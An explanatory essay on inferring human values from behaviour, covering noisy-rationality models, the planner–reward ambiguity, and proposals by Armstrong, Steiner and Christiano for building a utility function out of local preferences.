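# Building a human utility function from local preferences, and the problem of the lowest level

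## Why inferring values from behaviour requires a theory of mistakes

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to get machines to work out what a person wants, so that nobody has to write it down in advance. The evidence is mostly behaviour, such as purchases, clicks and the route someone takes home. But people make mistakes, and behaviour alone does not show when. In one family of proposals that responds to this difficulty, a researcher attributes many minor preferences to the person, each tied to one situation or sub-task, and combines them step by step into a single broad account of what the person values. When the person seems to have acted against their own wishes, the researcher hopes to explain the mistake using preferences already inferred at the level below. The worry is that the lowest level has no level below it to explain its mistakes.

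### From wants to behaviour and back

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. A reward function is a utility function given piece by piece, as a score for each state or action along the way. Someone crossing town for dinner might lose a few points for each street walked and gain many on sitting down at the right restaurant. A policy specifies what an agent does, or how likely it is to take each action, in every situation. For the walker, it would give a turn, or the odds of each turn, at every corner in town, including corners the walker never reaches.

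Reinforcement learning, the technique behind many game-playing programs, starts with a reward function and searches for a policy, or way of behaving, that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the task for "observed, optimal behavior" and found that even for optimal behaviour the answer is ambiguous, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For example, if the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal. They proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. Russell later promoted the method as a way for AI systems to learn human values. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, see the amount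 of available data as part of the method's appeal, since any record of human behaviour could be a source.

Economists linked preferences to behaviour before AI researchers did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to mental states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). In the simplest version of this approach, called revealed preference, X is at least as good as Y for a person if the person chose X from some set that also contained Y. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find much the same assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, in the training of language models on human ratings, and in recommender systems whose designers presume that people click on what they find most rewarding.

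In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, the economists Kőszegi and Rabin describe the traditional method of inferring values from choices as resting on a hypothesis of "100 percent rationality". When that hypothesis is false, the inference fails in ordinary situations. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who walks to a café that has closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. Similarly, someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it will seem to enjoy resetting passwords.

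An experiment by Nielsen, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, is evidence that some choices are mistakes rather than just unusual preferences. Participants reported, with money at stake, which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose among lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many revised those choices to fit the rule. They had made mistakes by their own standard, so an observer who treated their first choices as preferences would have inferred the wrong preferences.

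### Choice with noise

The usual repair is to let people err at random. In the version that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, take as their starting point, the probability that a person takes action a is

P(a) ∝ exp(α × EU(a))

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get the probabilities we compute the right-hand side for every available action and divide each result by the total. The number α, which is zero or more, sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. When α is zero the person chooses at random, and as α grows without limit the person gets closer to always choosing the best action.

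Suppose a person gets utility 2 from a meal at a vegetarian café and utility 1 from a doughnut shop. With a low α of 0.5, the two terms are exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, and the person picks the café about 62% of the time. With a high α of 5, the terms are exp(10) and exp(5), and the person picks the café about 99.3% of the time.

With two options, behaviour depends only on α multiplied by the gap in utility. A gap of 10 at α = 0.5 produces the same behaviour as a gap of 1 at α = 5, so an observer who doesn't know α can't tell a strong preference pursued carelessly from a weak one pursued carefully. If the observer does know α, mistakes show how strong the preference is. Someone who picks the café 62 times in 100 reveals how much better they like it, while a perfect maximiser would reveal only that they like it better.

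Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove something similar for people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film-watcher trying different genres. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time, the observer can learn which action is best but has no guarantee of learning the sizes of the rewards. If the observer assumes instead that the learner comes to choose according to the noisy formula, the observer can also estimate the sizes by counting past actions, given a convention that fixes their total.

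Researchers also call the formula Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several justifications for it, including that it spreads probability as evenly as possible while still matching certain features of the observed behaviour, and that it can describe a chooser who must spend energy to find out which option is best. It also works tolerably well as a model of how people interpret each other's choices. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum used it, with the noise parameter at 15, to predict how 480 participants would guess a person's next choice, for instance between two holiday packages, from a single earlier one. That application requires observers to treat others as roughly rational, but not to be right about it.

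### Errors that repeat

The formula always gives the better option a higher probability and makes serious errors rarer than minor ones. This fits a person reading a menu in a hurry, but not someone who errs in the same direction every day.

Evans and colleagues describe a person who smokes daily while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. Suppose an observer uses the noisy formula with α = 1 and starts out undecided between two hypotheses: abstaining is worth one unit more to this person than smoking, or smoking is worth one unit more than abstaining. The first hypothesis gives smoking a probability of about 27% on any given day, and the second about 73%. Each day of smoking therefore multiplies the odds for the second hypothesis by about 2.7. After ten days the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to one, and more data only make the error worse. Leaving α open, so that the observer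 can conclude that the person is just erratic, doesn't help much. The false preference still explains the record better than noise does, because someone choosing at random would smoke on all ten days only about once in a thousand tries, whereas a contented smoker with a high α would almost always do so.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a calculation of this kind on an imaginary procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by one unit, finishing brings a reward of unknown size, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A fully rational agent would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice cares about the paper and does it on the last day. After six days of waiting, inference with the noisy model assigned a high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished it after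 all, the estimate returned roughly to its starting point, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise, so nine days of observation had provided almost no information about how much she cared. A rival model that allowed for a bias towards the present never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

A model that is wrong about what a person values can often still predict their behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of an important goal on day 100. A system that models this person as enjoying boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. Similarly, assuming that the smoker likes smoking predicts their behaviour very well, even though it describes their values poorly.

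Researchers in the field already know this. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list noisy choice as one of the three most common models linking behaviour to preference, and say that all three are misspecified, meaning that they don't match how people actually decide. Researchers still use the formula largely because it is convenient and has no obvious replacement.

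### The planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call what the observer has been assuming a planner, which is a map from reward functions to policies. Given what a person wants, it returns how that person would behave, mistakes included. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. Perfect maximisation is one planner, the noisy formula for a given α is another, and "give in to whatever is within reach" is a third.

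The observer sees only the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Many pairs of p and R can produce the same policy. Someone who smokes every day may like smoking and reliably maximise their reward. They may also want to quit but yield to whatever is within reach, or smoke out of habit regardless of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, with a suitable planner, any behaviour fits any reward function. Their proof assumes the observer already knows the complete policy, so watching for longer would not solve the problem.

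Once the planner is known, even badly mistaken behaviour becomes informative. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who bets on coin flips. After three heads in a row, she takes a bet with lower stakes because it pays more on tails. After three tails she does the reverse, and with no previous flips she takes the higher stakes. She seems to believe that the other side is "due", an error psychologists call the gambler's fallacy. She is then offered bets that pay in fruit. After three heads, she turns down a bet that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and takes one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. On its own this choice is baffling, because she gets one less piece of fruit whichever way the coin lands. But she expects tails, and she chose the bet that pays oranges on tails. Someone who knows about her mistake can therefore infer that she prefers oranges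 to apples, which the choice alone would not show.

That conclusion assumes that her taste for money does not depend on the coin. A critic could insist that she believes nothing odd about coins and just enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) call such preferences "wacky" in their later chapter, *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*. That seems fair, but no bet she makes could refute the critic. They add that economists who assume perfect rationality face the same problem. A person might choose candy over an apple whenever both are on offer and still be happier with only the apple in the house, because having the option of candy torments her. Her choices between candy and apple cannot show whether this is true.

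People make assumptions like these about one another all the time. Evans and colleagues divided 120 participants into two groups and told both about a character who had earlier gone to a vegetarian café. One group then saw the character head for the café again but end up in a doughnut shop on the way, while the other saw the character reach the café by a longer route that avoided the shop. The first group rated highest the explanation that the character had given in to temptation, and the second the explanation that the character was avoiding it. Participants were evidently assuming a planner different from the noisy formula.

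### Small matters and large ones

One natural place to look for a planner is where people make few mistakes, because the simplest planner, "does what is best", is nearly right there. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend something close to this. They suggest that a good theory of mistakes will often include assumptions about when people don't make mistakes, because their behaviour in those circumstances shows most directly what they prefer.

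Small choices seem well suited to inferring values because they leave less room for error. Picking one piece of candy over another may express little more than a liking for it, whereas choosing a university course depends on what one believes the course will lead to and how one weighs those results, and a person can go wrong at either step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this pair to show why complex choices need a more elaborate analysis. Steinhardt and Evans accept that an observer can treat people as knowing everything relevant in narrow tasks, such as choosing favourite photos from a display, but say this would be wrong for most real tasks. Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008), a blog summary of work by the economist John Beshears and co-authors, adds that practice matters too. People probably get a better deal on groceries than on a used car because they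 have bought groceries far more often.

This is suggestive but not proof. Nielsen's participants were making small, self-contained choices when they erred. Smoking a cigarette is also a small choice, familiar and quickly rewarding, yet it is the textbook example of a choice that misleads observers about what a person values. Perhaps it misleads only when an observer infers too much from it. A daily cigarette is fairly good evidence that the smoker, in the grip of a craving, would rather have a cigarette than go without, but it is almost no evidence of how they want to live. The hope behind building values up from small preferences is that a researcher can collect many inferences this narrow, each fairly safe, and combine them into an account that correctly ranks the wish to quit above the craving.

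## What counts as a local preference

A scheme that builds a person's values up from narrow inferences works like a recursive program, which solves a large problem by first solving smaller versions of it, down to versions it can solve directly. The scheme's base case turns data about the person into local preferences, which a researcher attributes to the person only within one situation, sub-task or simplified picture of the world. A combination rule turns several local preferences into a broader one, and the researcher can apply it again to the results. The scheme also needs a stopping point, where a single utility function covers every outcome.

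The base case produces functions u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and each uᵢ assigns numbers only to outcomes in its domain Dᵢ. The combination rule takes some of these functions and returns one whose domain includes all of theirs. For example, preferences about breakfasts, lunches and dinners might combine into a preference about diets, which might then combine with preferences about work and friendship into a preference about ways of living. The scheme stops when one function U remains and its domain includes all outcomes.

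Above the base case, the scheme infers values from other values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that models of how people read one another's minds can infer values this way as well as from behaviour, and that researchers have overlooked this because they so often represent values as simple utility functions.

Few authors supply all three parts. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the proof that any behaviour fits any reward function, aims to end with a single utility function. Charlie Steiner and Paul Christiano, two other alignment researchers, describe local preferences without promising to merge them all, but each of their ideas could still serve as a base case.

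### Three meanings of "lower"

A preference can be lower than another in scope, grain or order. What someone likes to eat is narrower in scope than how they want to live, because it covers less of their life. Steering through a bend is finer in grain than winning a race, because it is one small step in the race. Liking cigarettes is lower in order than wishing not to like them. The wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences or about how someone should infer or combine them.

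A preference can be local in one of these senses and not in another, though the senses are easy to confuse. The wish not to like cigarettes is higher in order than a wish for world peace but far narrower in scope. A driver's preference for braking gently concerns the smallest steps of driving but applies on every trip.

The difference matters when a scheme tries to explain mistakes by looking at the level below. For example, bad steering can explain why a driver lost a race they wanted to win, but a taste for noodles doesn't explain why the same driver chose the wrong career.

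### Comparisons inside a mental model

In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong describes a partial preference as a preference that exists within someone's internal model, such as "this painting is better than that one" or "that was embarrassing".

His first formal definition, in *Partial preferences and models* (2019), splits the description of a world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which they are ignoring. Let y stand for a setting of the foreground and z for a setting of the background. A partial preference consists of two foreground settings, y⁺ and y⁻, and the judgement that

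for every z, the world y⁺ + z is better than the world y⁻ + z

where the plus sign puts the two halves of the description together. Someone deciding whether to walk or run home may be thinking about how tired they are and how people will look at them. Sweden's GDP and the position of the Voyager 2 space probe belong to the background. They stay there only within a reasonable range, since a probe about to land on the walker's head would affect their pace. "Every z" therefore has to mean every fairly ordinary z.

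Armstrong later marked this definition as obsolete. It compares only two sets of worlds, so it can't express a preference for one more person to exist, which applies to worlds with two people, three people and so on. In *Toy model piece 1* he tried a looser definition that allowed any ranking with ties and gaps. A reader applied his method for turning such rankings into utilities to two unconnected rankings, A < B < C < D and X < Y < Z, and D got a higher utility than Z. The reader then added two near-copies of X, each differing by the position of a single atom and each very slightly worse. By the reader's calculation, Z now had a higher utility than D. Armstrong replied that each partial preference stands for a single mental model in which all preferences have the same weight, so none can be extremely weak compared with the others. He later dropped this definition too, because it allowed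 too many kinds of structure and needed a complicated procedure to turn them into utilities.

The version in *Toy model piece #4* (2019) is stricter. It takes a set S of worlds and a one-to-one map l, which sends each world in S to a counterpart that differs in the respect the person is thinking about. "One-to-one" means that no two worlds share a counterpart. The person has the partial preference if, for every world s in S,

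s is better than l(s)

When the preference is for chocolate ice cream over a kick in the groin, l replaces the ice cream with the kick. When the preference is about population, l removes one person. Applying l repeatedly then produces a chain of worlds with fewer and fewer people, which ends when nobody is left. Someone who prefers apples to both bananas and peaches has two partial preferences on this definition, because l can give the apple world only one counterpart.

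A partial preference ranks two worlds only if they are on the same chain. A village and a civilisation spread across the stars can each gain or lose a person, but their chains may have no world in common, so the preference for one more person doesn't determine which is better. Even a preference that applies to nearly every world can be local in this way.

Armstrong would find partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, though an answer can reveal more than one. He asks, for example, whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, given a 10% chance that all of them die. In his own reply, he considers the relic's age, the millions who might appreciate it and the years of life the firefighters could lose, and he labels these likings and concerns "base level" partial preferences. He also warns himself about favouring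 the status quo and adopts a rule of treating a 10% chance of ten deaths like one certain death. He labels the warning and the rule partial meta-preferences. His final verdict is neither kind, because no single model contains it. A flat answer of "no object is worth a human life" would have been a simple partial preference.

For Armstrong, the base level is mainly the lowest in order. Each comparison also tends to be narrow in scope, since the person keeps everything else fixed. Before inferring a comparison, a researcher has to know which mental model the person is using and what its parts refer to, including what in a brain stands for "relic" or "firefighter". The researcher must also decide that such comparisons count as preferences. This is a normative assumption, one about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and behaviour alone cannot confirm it.

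### Preferences as useful predictions

Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about inferring human values, starts instead from an observer trying to predict a person. Steiner calls a preference competent if treating the person as an agent with that preference is very useful for predicting them across a wide range of situations. For example, someone competently prefers two bananas to one if assuming this preference reliably predicts what they do. If their answer depends on which arguments about bananas they read first, or on the question's wording, the preference is incompetent, even if they report it sincerely.

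Steiner suggests scoring a model of a person by the bits of information it saves in predicting behaviour, minus the bits it takes to write the model down. Suppose an observer with no model gives even odds each time the person picks one banana or two, so that each choice carries one bit. A model that correctly gives a 95% chance of picking two cuts this to an average of about 0.29 bits. Over 100 choices it saves about 71 bits, and if it takes 20 bits to write down, it scores about 51. If the person picks two only 55% of the time, a correct 20-bit model saves less than one bit over 100 choices and scores about −19.

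The score measures how well the preference explains what the person does, not how often they get what they want. Someone who has only had one banana at a time can competently prefer two, if that preference explains how they have reacted to having one.

Competent preferences are local mainly in scope. Steiner compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes gases well under some conditions but isn't meant to be fundamental. *Humans aren't agents*, also by Steiner, gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the furnace when its sensor is cold. It behaves as if it wants the house to be warm. If someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing about them, so it now seems to want only the downstairs to be warm. An observer can find a description that covers both cases, but it will refer less to wants and more to voltages. Likewise, Steiner expects that he would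 have behaved like a lover of fresh fruit in the environment of his distant ancestors, whereas with Doritos in reach he eats Doritos. "Likes things that taste good" covers both environments, but it is a less idealised picture of him. In his view, there is no correct degree of idealisation at which his true values appear.

A high score doesn't make a preference important. A daily smoker's liking for cigarettes predicts their behaviour much better than their wish to quit does. Steiner recognises that competence and importance differ, and he uses meta-preferences to help close the gap, since people classify some of their own patterns as addiction or bias rather than real preferences. This is sensible, but it means that the score alone cannot determine which preferences are important.

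Before scoring anything, the observer needs to know which models count as models of an agent, and Steiner admits that he has not fully specified this. The observer also needs to know which actions are really open to the person. For example, Steiner would cure cancer if he made some particular sequence of physical movements, but his not making them doesn't show that he prefers cancer.

### Goals inside a plan

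Plans suggest a different kind of local preference. In *Hierarchical planning context agents*, Steiner describes an agent that plans within "contexts", each a simplified model of the world with its own states and actions. A reward function scores the states of one context and isn't designed to apply elsewhere. When the agent chooses an action such as "go to the store", that action sets the goal for a more detailed context, and this repeats until the chosen action is a muscle movement.

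"Lower" here means more fine-grained, though Steiner doesn't require a strict order. Going to the store, for example, can be both above and below operating the bicycle. A cyclist on the way to the store may notice that the bike light has died and decide to buy batteries, which leads back to "go to the store" with a different reward function.

In this picture, lower-level goals come from higher-level ones. The cyclist wants to put on shoes in order to ride, and wants to ride in order to get groceries. At the lowest level, the agent activates a particular muscle at 9% intensity, which hardly anyone cares about for its own sake. A researcher who builds up a person's values from their smallest actions would therefore start where the person has the least to value. To infer any of these rewards, the researcher must also first know which contexts the person plans in and which context each action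 leads to. Steiner leaves open whether an observer could learn this about real people.

Paul Christiano's sub-goals are a simpler candidate for local preferences. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, his essay, describes two ends of a spectrum. A system at the ambitious end learns what a person wants over the very long term. It could go on pursuing its user's goals if the user died tomorrow, and it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. A system at the narrow end learns the sub-goals and instrumental values (things wanted for the sake of something else) that the person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct mistakes that the person could recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't replace their short-term goals with very different ones meant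 to serve their deeper values better.

Christiano considers the ambitious approach very hard. People often give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and the system would also have to extend their values to radically unfamiliar situations. The narrow approach looks more tractable, but he acknowledges serious doubt about whether learning people's everyday sub-goals would be enough. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people do, and people will eventually want to use that ability.

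He still thinks that narrow learning may achieve more than it seems to. Some instrumental goals are far-reaching, such as acquiring resources, understanding the world better and staying in control of one's AI systems. People who pursue their short-term goals with AI assistants might also form and carry out very sophisticated plans. Or a system could use narrow preferences to help someone deliberate, catching errors that conflict with what the person is trying to do at each step. "Valuable" could then mean whatever they would judge valuable after long deliberation. In this way, the person would do much of the work of combining local preferences into broad ones.

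Christiano uses "narrow" mostly to mean fine-grained, since a sub-goal is a step towards something else. A narrow preference can still have a wide scope. For example, staying in control of one's AI systems could matter to every part of a life for decades. His approach doesn't require anyone to settle the person's ultimate values first, but the system has to identify what the person is trying to do and which corrections they would accept as improvements. To pursue far-reaching goals, it would also have to represent concepts such as "meaningful control" reliably.

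### Dancing and sugar

Steiner likes dancing and the taste of sugar. When he thinks about dancing, he pictures it as a chunk of his day, alongside playing computer games or taking the bus. When he thinks about sugar, he pictures short sensations in his body, alongside stretching his back or feeling sandpaper. It seems obvious to him that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home and eat sugar continually, but neither preference alone rules this out.

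An evening could have both dancing and sugar, only dancing, only sugar, or neither. Under Armstrong's definition, the liking for dancing compares evenings that differ only in the dancing, so it ranks "both" above "only sugar" and "only dancing" above "neither". The liking for sugar ranks "both" above "only dancing" and "only sugar" above "neither". Together they put "both" first and "neither" last, but they don't rank the other two against each other. If a researcher asked, "Would you give up dancing for unlimited sugar?", the answer would be new information, either a third partial preference or, if the person had to think it through, a composite of several.

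By Steiner's account, both likings may be competent, each within its own model of him. A larger model that included evenings as well as sensations might predict that he won't become a sugar hermit, which would count in its favor. But the search for more detailed models has no natural end. Taken far enough, it implies that whatever a person did is what they wanted, and Steiner doesn't want anyone to model him that way. He therefore treats the choice of model as a matter for his meta-preferences, and considers comparing preferences across models an open problem.

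A planner's contexts don't rank the liking for sugar below the liking for dancing either. The liking for sugar is finer-grained, since a taste lasts a few seconds and a dance takes up an evening. But tasting sugar isn't a step in dancing, so the liking for sugar isn't a lower preference that could explain anything about the dancing. Both are first-order preferences, because they are for things and not for other preferences. The reward functions can't rank them, because a score of 5 for an evening in one context and a score of 3 for a taste in another have no common unit.

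A narrow value learner of Christiano's kind could book the dance class, buy the sweets, and ask its user what to do if the two ever clashed. A scheme that must produce a single utility function has to rank an evening with only dancing against one with only sweets itself, so it needs a relative weight for dancing and sugar that neither preference provides.

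## Combining local preferences into one utility function

A researcher has to put separate preferences on one scale to rank an evening of dancing against an evening of sweets. Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda proposes a way to do this. The method combines one person's partial preferences, taken at about one moment, into a single utility function. Armstrong wants the function to be adequate, even if it is ugly, because a search for elegance might sacrifice things the person cares about.

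Armstrong wants a utility function for practical reasons. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, he argues that people with inconsistent preferences lose things they value for no gain. He also argues that as people get better at changing their own minds, their preferences will move towards a utility function anyway, perhaps in a direction they can't control. He would rather build a stable function on purpose.

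### Armstrong's procedure

The first step is to collect partial preferences with short hypothetical questions, which Armstrong calls one-step hypotheticals. They have to be short because asking about a preference can create it, and a long conversation can create an extreme one. Each answer gives a comparison and a weight for how strongly the person holds that preference. Armstrong would lower the weight of answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, even if the person feels certain.

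He then has to translate the comparisons from the person's mental models into a shared description of the world. To find what represents "rich" in someone's brain, he would look for internal variables that predict facts such as how much money the person has. Many concepts go together so closely in ordinary life that it hardly matters which one a variable represents, but it matters more in stranger settings, where one concept can apply without the others. For example, a preference for "natural" products might have to become a preference for healthy, traditional and non-polluting ones, which are easier to identify in an unfamiliar world.

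Next, Armstrong would group similar preferences and extend each group to all possible worlds, so that a fear of being mugged might become an aversion to violence and theft wherever they occur. He wrote that standard machine learning seemed able to do this. A reader objected that they value positive conscious experiences but couldn't say whether an arbitrary physical system was having any. Armstrong agreed that machine learning was not yet up to the task, and said the problem belonged to the translation step. This seems right, but it means the translation step includes some unsolved philosophy.

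Once the preferences cover all worlds, Armstrong scales them, multiplies each by its weight and adds them together. He expects this step to turn most contradictions into compromises. For instance, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

Some meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences. If someone wants to be more generous, their generous preferences would count for more. A weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong ordinary preference, so a vague wish to live by some formal standard wouldn't cancel a person's love for someone in particular. Other meta-preferences are about how to combine preferences, such as a philosopher's wish for higher-order preferences to count for more. To avoid circularity, Armstrong puts meta-preferences in an order and lets each one affect only those below it. He has no settled treatment for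 meta-preferences that refer to themselves, such as "all simple meta-preferences should be penalised", which is itself a simple meta-preference.

The finished function should leave out the person's factual errors. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the function would include happiness and respect. An AI using it would steer them away from the relationship if that expectation were wrong. But Armstrong doesn't try to improve anyone's morals, so a selfish person's function would also be selfish.

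He accepts that many of the choices are arbitrary but hopes they won't matter much, mainly because people also have very general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die. These would pull the total away from a disaster that the other preferences might produce by accident.

### Steiner's doubts

Charlie Steiner likes this outline more than most proposals for value learning, but he suspects that much of the difficulty remains in the details. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he asks whether recovering the mental model behind each comparison would require an artificial version of the intentional stance, the strategies people use to understand one another as having beliefs and aims. If so, the machine would need much of the ability to infer human values before it could collect its first partial preference.

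The translation step needs the same ability. Steiner gives the example of someone who wants to stay healthy. Today, defining health in everyday terms or by the state of each organ would lead to much the same recommendations. With better technology the recommendations might differ, because someone who wants to be healthy could be happy to become a cyborg, whereas someone who wants to preserve their organs would refuse. A machine that translated the wish into the wrong terms might make no visible mistake until then.

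Armstrong largely agrees that the early steps are the hard ones. In the agenda, he describes combining partial preferences as fairly robust and defining them as tricky. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that people tend to have strong opinions about how the pieces are combined, because they can see how that works, but that identifying the pieces matters more.

Steiner also distrusts meta-preferences. People often state principles of reasoning that would be disastrous to follow, so if he already distrusts an AI, adding steps that rely on such principles makes him distrust it more. He thinks Armstrong needs these steps because the scheme never builds one explicit model of the person that could make their answers consistent. Instead, it asks them many isolated questions and relies on their own principles to reconcile the answers. A commenter suggested a more direct approach,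 in which the machine finds cases where reasonable interpretations of a person's values conflict and asks about those. Steiner replied that these would tend to be the hardest questions, which people often answer badly, sometimes with great confidence.

Armstrong's design limits the damage from a bad principle, because the principle is weighed against strongly held ordinary preferences and the designers can check the finished function against a few criteria of their own. In *Toy model #6*, he adds that a person's rational preferences should dominate only if that person gives great weight to their own rationality, since someone who can't find the flaw in an argument may still be right to reject it. But a bad principle that a person holds strongly would still have a large effect, which is what worries Steiner.

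### When preferences can be added

Adding preferences can go wrong even when the researcher has collected the right ones. The online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone choosing between a small central flat for £800 a month and a larger suburban one for £600. They score the central flat +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, and the suburban one −2, +3 and −1. The suburban flat wins 0 to −2. They then add two more considerations, a short commute and getting up later, and score each +1 for the central flat and −1 for the suburban one. Now the central flat wins 0 to −2, because they have counted its location three times.

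This could easily happen in a scheme that collects very many small preferences. Grouping similar ones should help, but the researcher has to know which ones overlap.

Adding is safe when preferences are strongly separable, which means that how a person ranks options differing in some respects never depends on the respects in which the options agree. For a renter who cares only about size, location and cost, this would mean that their choice between a large suburban flat and a small central one stays the same whatever rent the two flats share. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, if a person's ranking of all combinations is complete and free of cycles, and at least three attributes matter to them, it can take the form

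U(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = V₁(a₁) + V₂(a₂) + … + Vₙ(aₙ)

exactly when it is strongly separable. Here aᵢ is the value of attribute i, such as a rent of £500, and Vᵢ gives that value a score. (With infinitely many combinations, the theorem may need a further technical condition.)

Many ordinary preferences aren't separable. For example, if someone wants to eat something different from what they have already eaten this week, how much they want noodles at lunch depends on their other meals. A researcher who added up their preferences one meal at a time might serve them noodles every day. The textbook suggests that in such cases the list of attributes may not capture what the person fundamentally wants. Adding "variety" to the list would fix this case, but the researcher would first have to notice that it was missing, and asking about one lunch would not reveal that.

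Even when preferences are separable, the researcher must still weight them against each other. If a function V represents someone's preferences about dancing, so does aV + b for any positive a and any b. The choice of b doesn't affect how outcomes are ranked, because it adds the same amount to every total. But a sets how much dancing counts against everything else, and preferences about dancing alone can't determine its value.

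One convention is to divide each score by the best score available in its context. Suppose the best dancing on offer is a dance class, which scores 4, and the best sugar on offer is a bag of sweets, which scores 3. Both scale to 1, so they tie. Then the person hears about a grand ball, which scores 8. The class falls to 0.5 and ranks below the sweets, although the person hasn't changed their mind about either.

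When the attributes are fine-grained enough, an additive representation of the kind Debreu described fixes the exchange rates. But the researcher must start with the person's ranking of whole combinations, including evenings with only dancing against evenings with only sweets, and the local preferences don't include that ranking. Armstrong considers both a principled convention and asking people directly about trade-offs. Asking seems better when people have an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. If so, the exchange rate between those values would come from the researcher.

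### Fitting one function to many comparisons

Armstrong found a different fault in his first method of adding preferences. In *Toy model piece #5*, he considers a person with five equally strong preferences: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D, and B over E. His first method in effect gave the preferred option in each pair half a point and took half a point from the other. A and B both get 1 point, although the person prefers A to B. B ties with A because it is compared with more options that it beats, and one more such comparison would put B ahead.

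His new method treats each comparison as a target for the gap between two utilities. If the person prefers xᵢ to yᵢ with weight wᵢ, then U(xᵢ) − U(yᵢ) should be as close to wᵢ as possible. The researcher therefore chooses the function U that minimises

Σᵢ (wᵢ − (U(xᵢ) − U(yᵢ)))²

This is a least-squares fit, like drawing the best straight line through scattered points. With every weight equal to 1, it gives A = 2/3, B = 0, C = −2/3 and D = E = −1, so A is now ahead of B. Armstrong also multiplies each squared error by the weight of its comparison, so that strong preferences have more influence. He reasons that people who only slightly prefer one thing to another usually don't mind much if the order comes out wrong.

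The same method can rank the evenings with dancing and sweets. Let d be the weight of the liking for dancing and s the weight of the liking for sweets. An evening with both gets d + s, one with only dancing gets d, one with only sweets gets s, and one with neither gets 0. These numbers fit every comparison perfectly, and an evening with only dancing ranks above one with only sweets if d is greater than s. This last comparison depends on the person having reported both weights on the same scale. A reader of Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* pointed out that people find it hard to use a consistent scale across several orders of magnitude of value, and may not know that they are failing.

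If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of options, the fit doesn't determine how one group compares with the other. Armstrong then gives both groups the same average utility. When a reader of *Toy model piece #5* asked for the intuition behind this, the first reason given was that there is no information about how the groups compare. The choice can have strange results. In Armstrong's full toy model, a robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. It prefers an egg not to move along a conveyor belt towards the exit, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. Suppose the belt has four positions, each one unit worse than the one before. If their average utility is 0, the positions get 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Since the floor gets 0, an egg at the start of the belt counts as better off than an egg on the floor, which Armstrong agrees makes no sense.

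He also gives the robot a meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should matter. This reduces the weight of the belt preferences to zero, which removes the odd values. A robot without that meta-preference would have kept them.

### Comparisons that form cycles

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. People sometimes prefer C to A instead, which creates a cycle. No utility function can reproduce a cycle, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

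A least-squares fit still gives an answer. Suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 1. If the utilities average zero and every squared error counts equally, the best fit is A = 1/3, B = 0 and C = −1/3. This fit shrinks each of the first two differences from 2 to 1/3 and reverses the third, putting A above C by 2/3.

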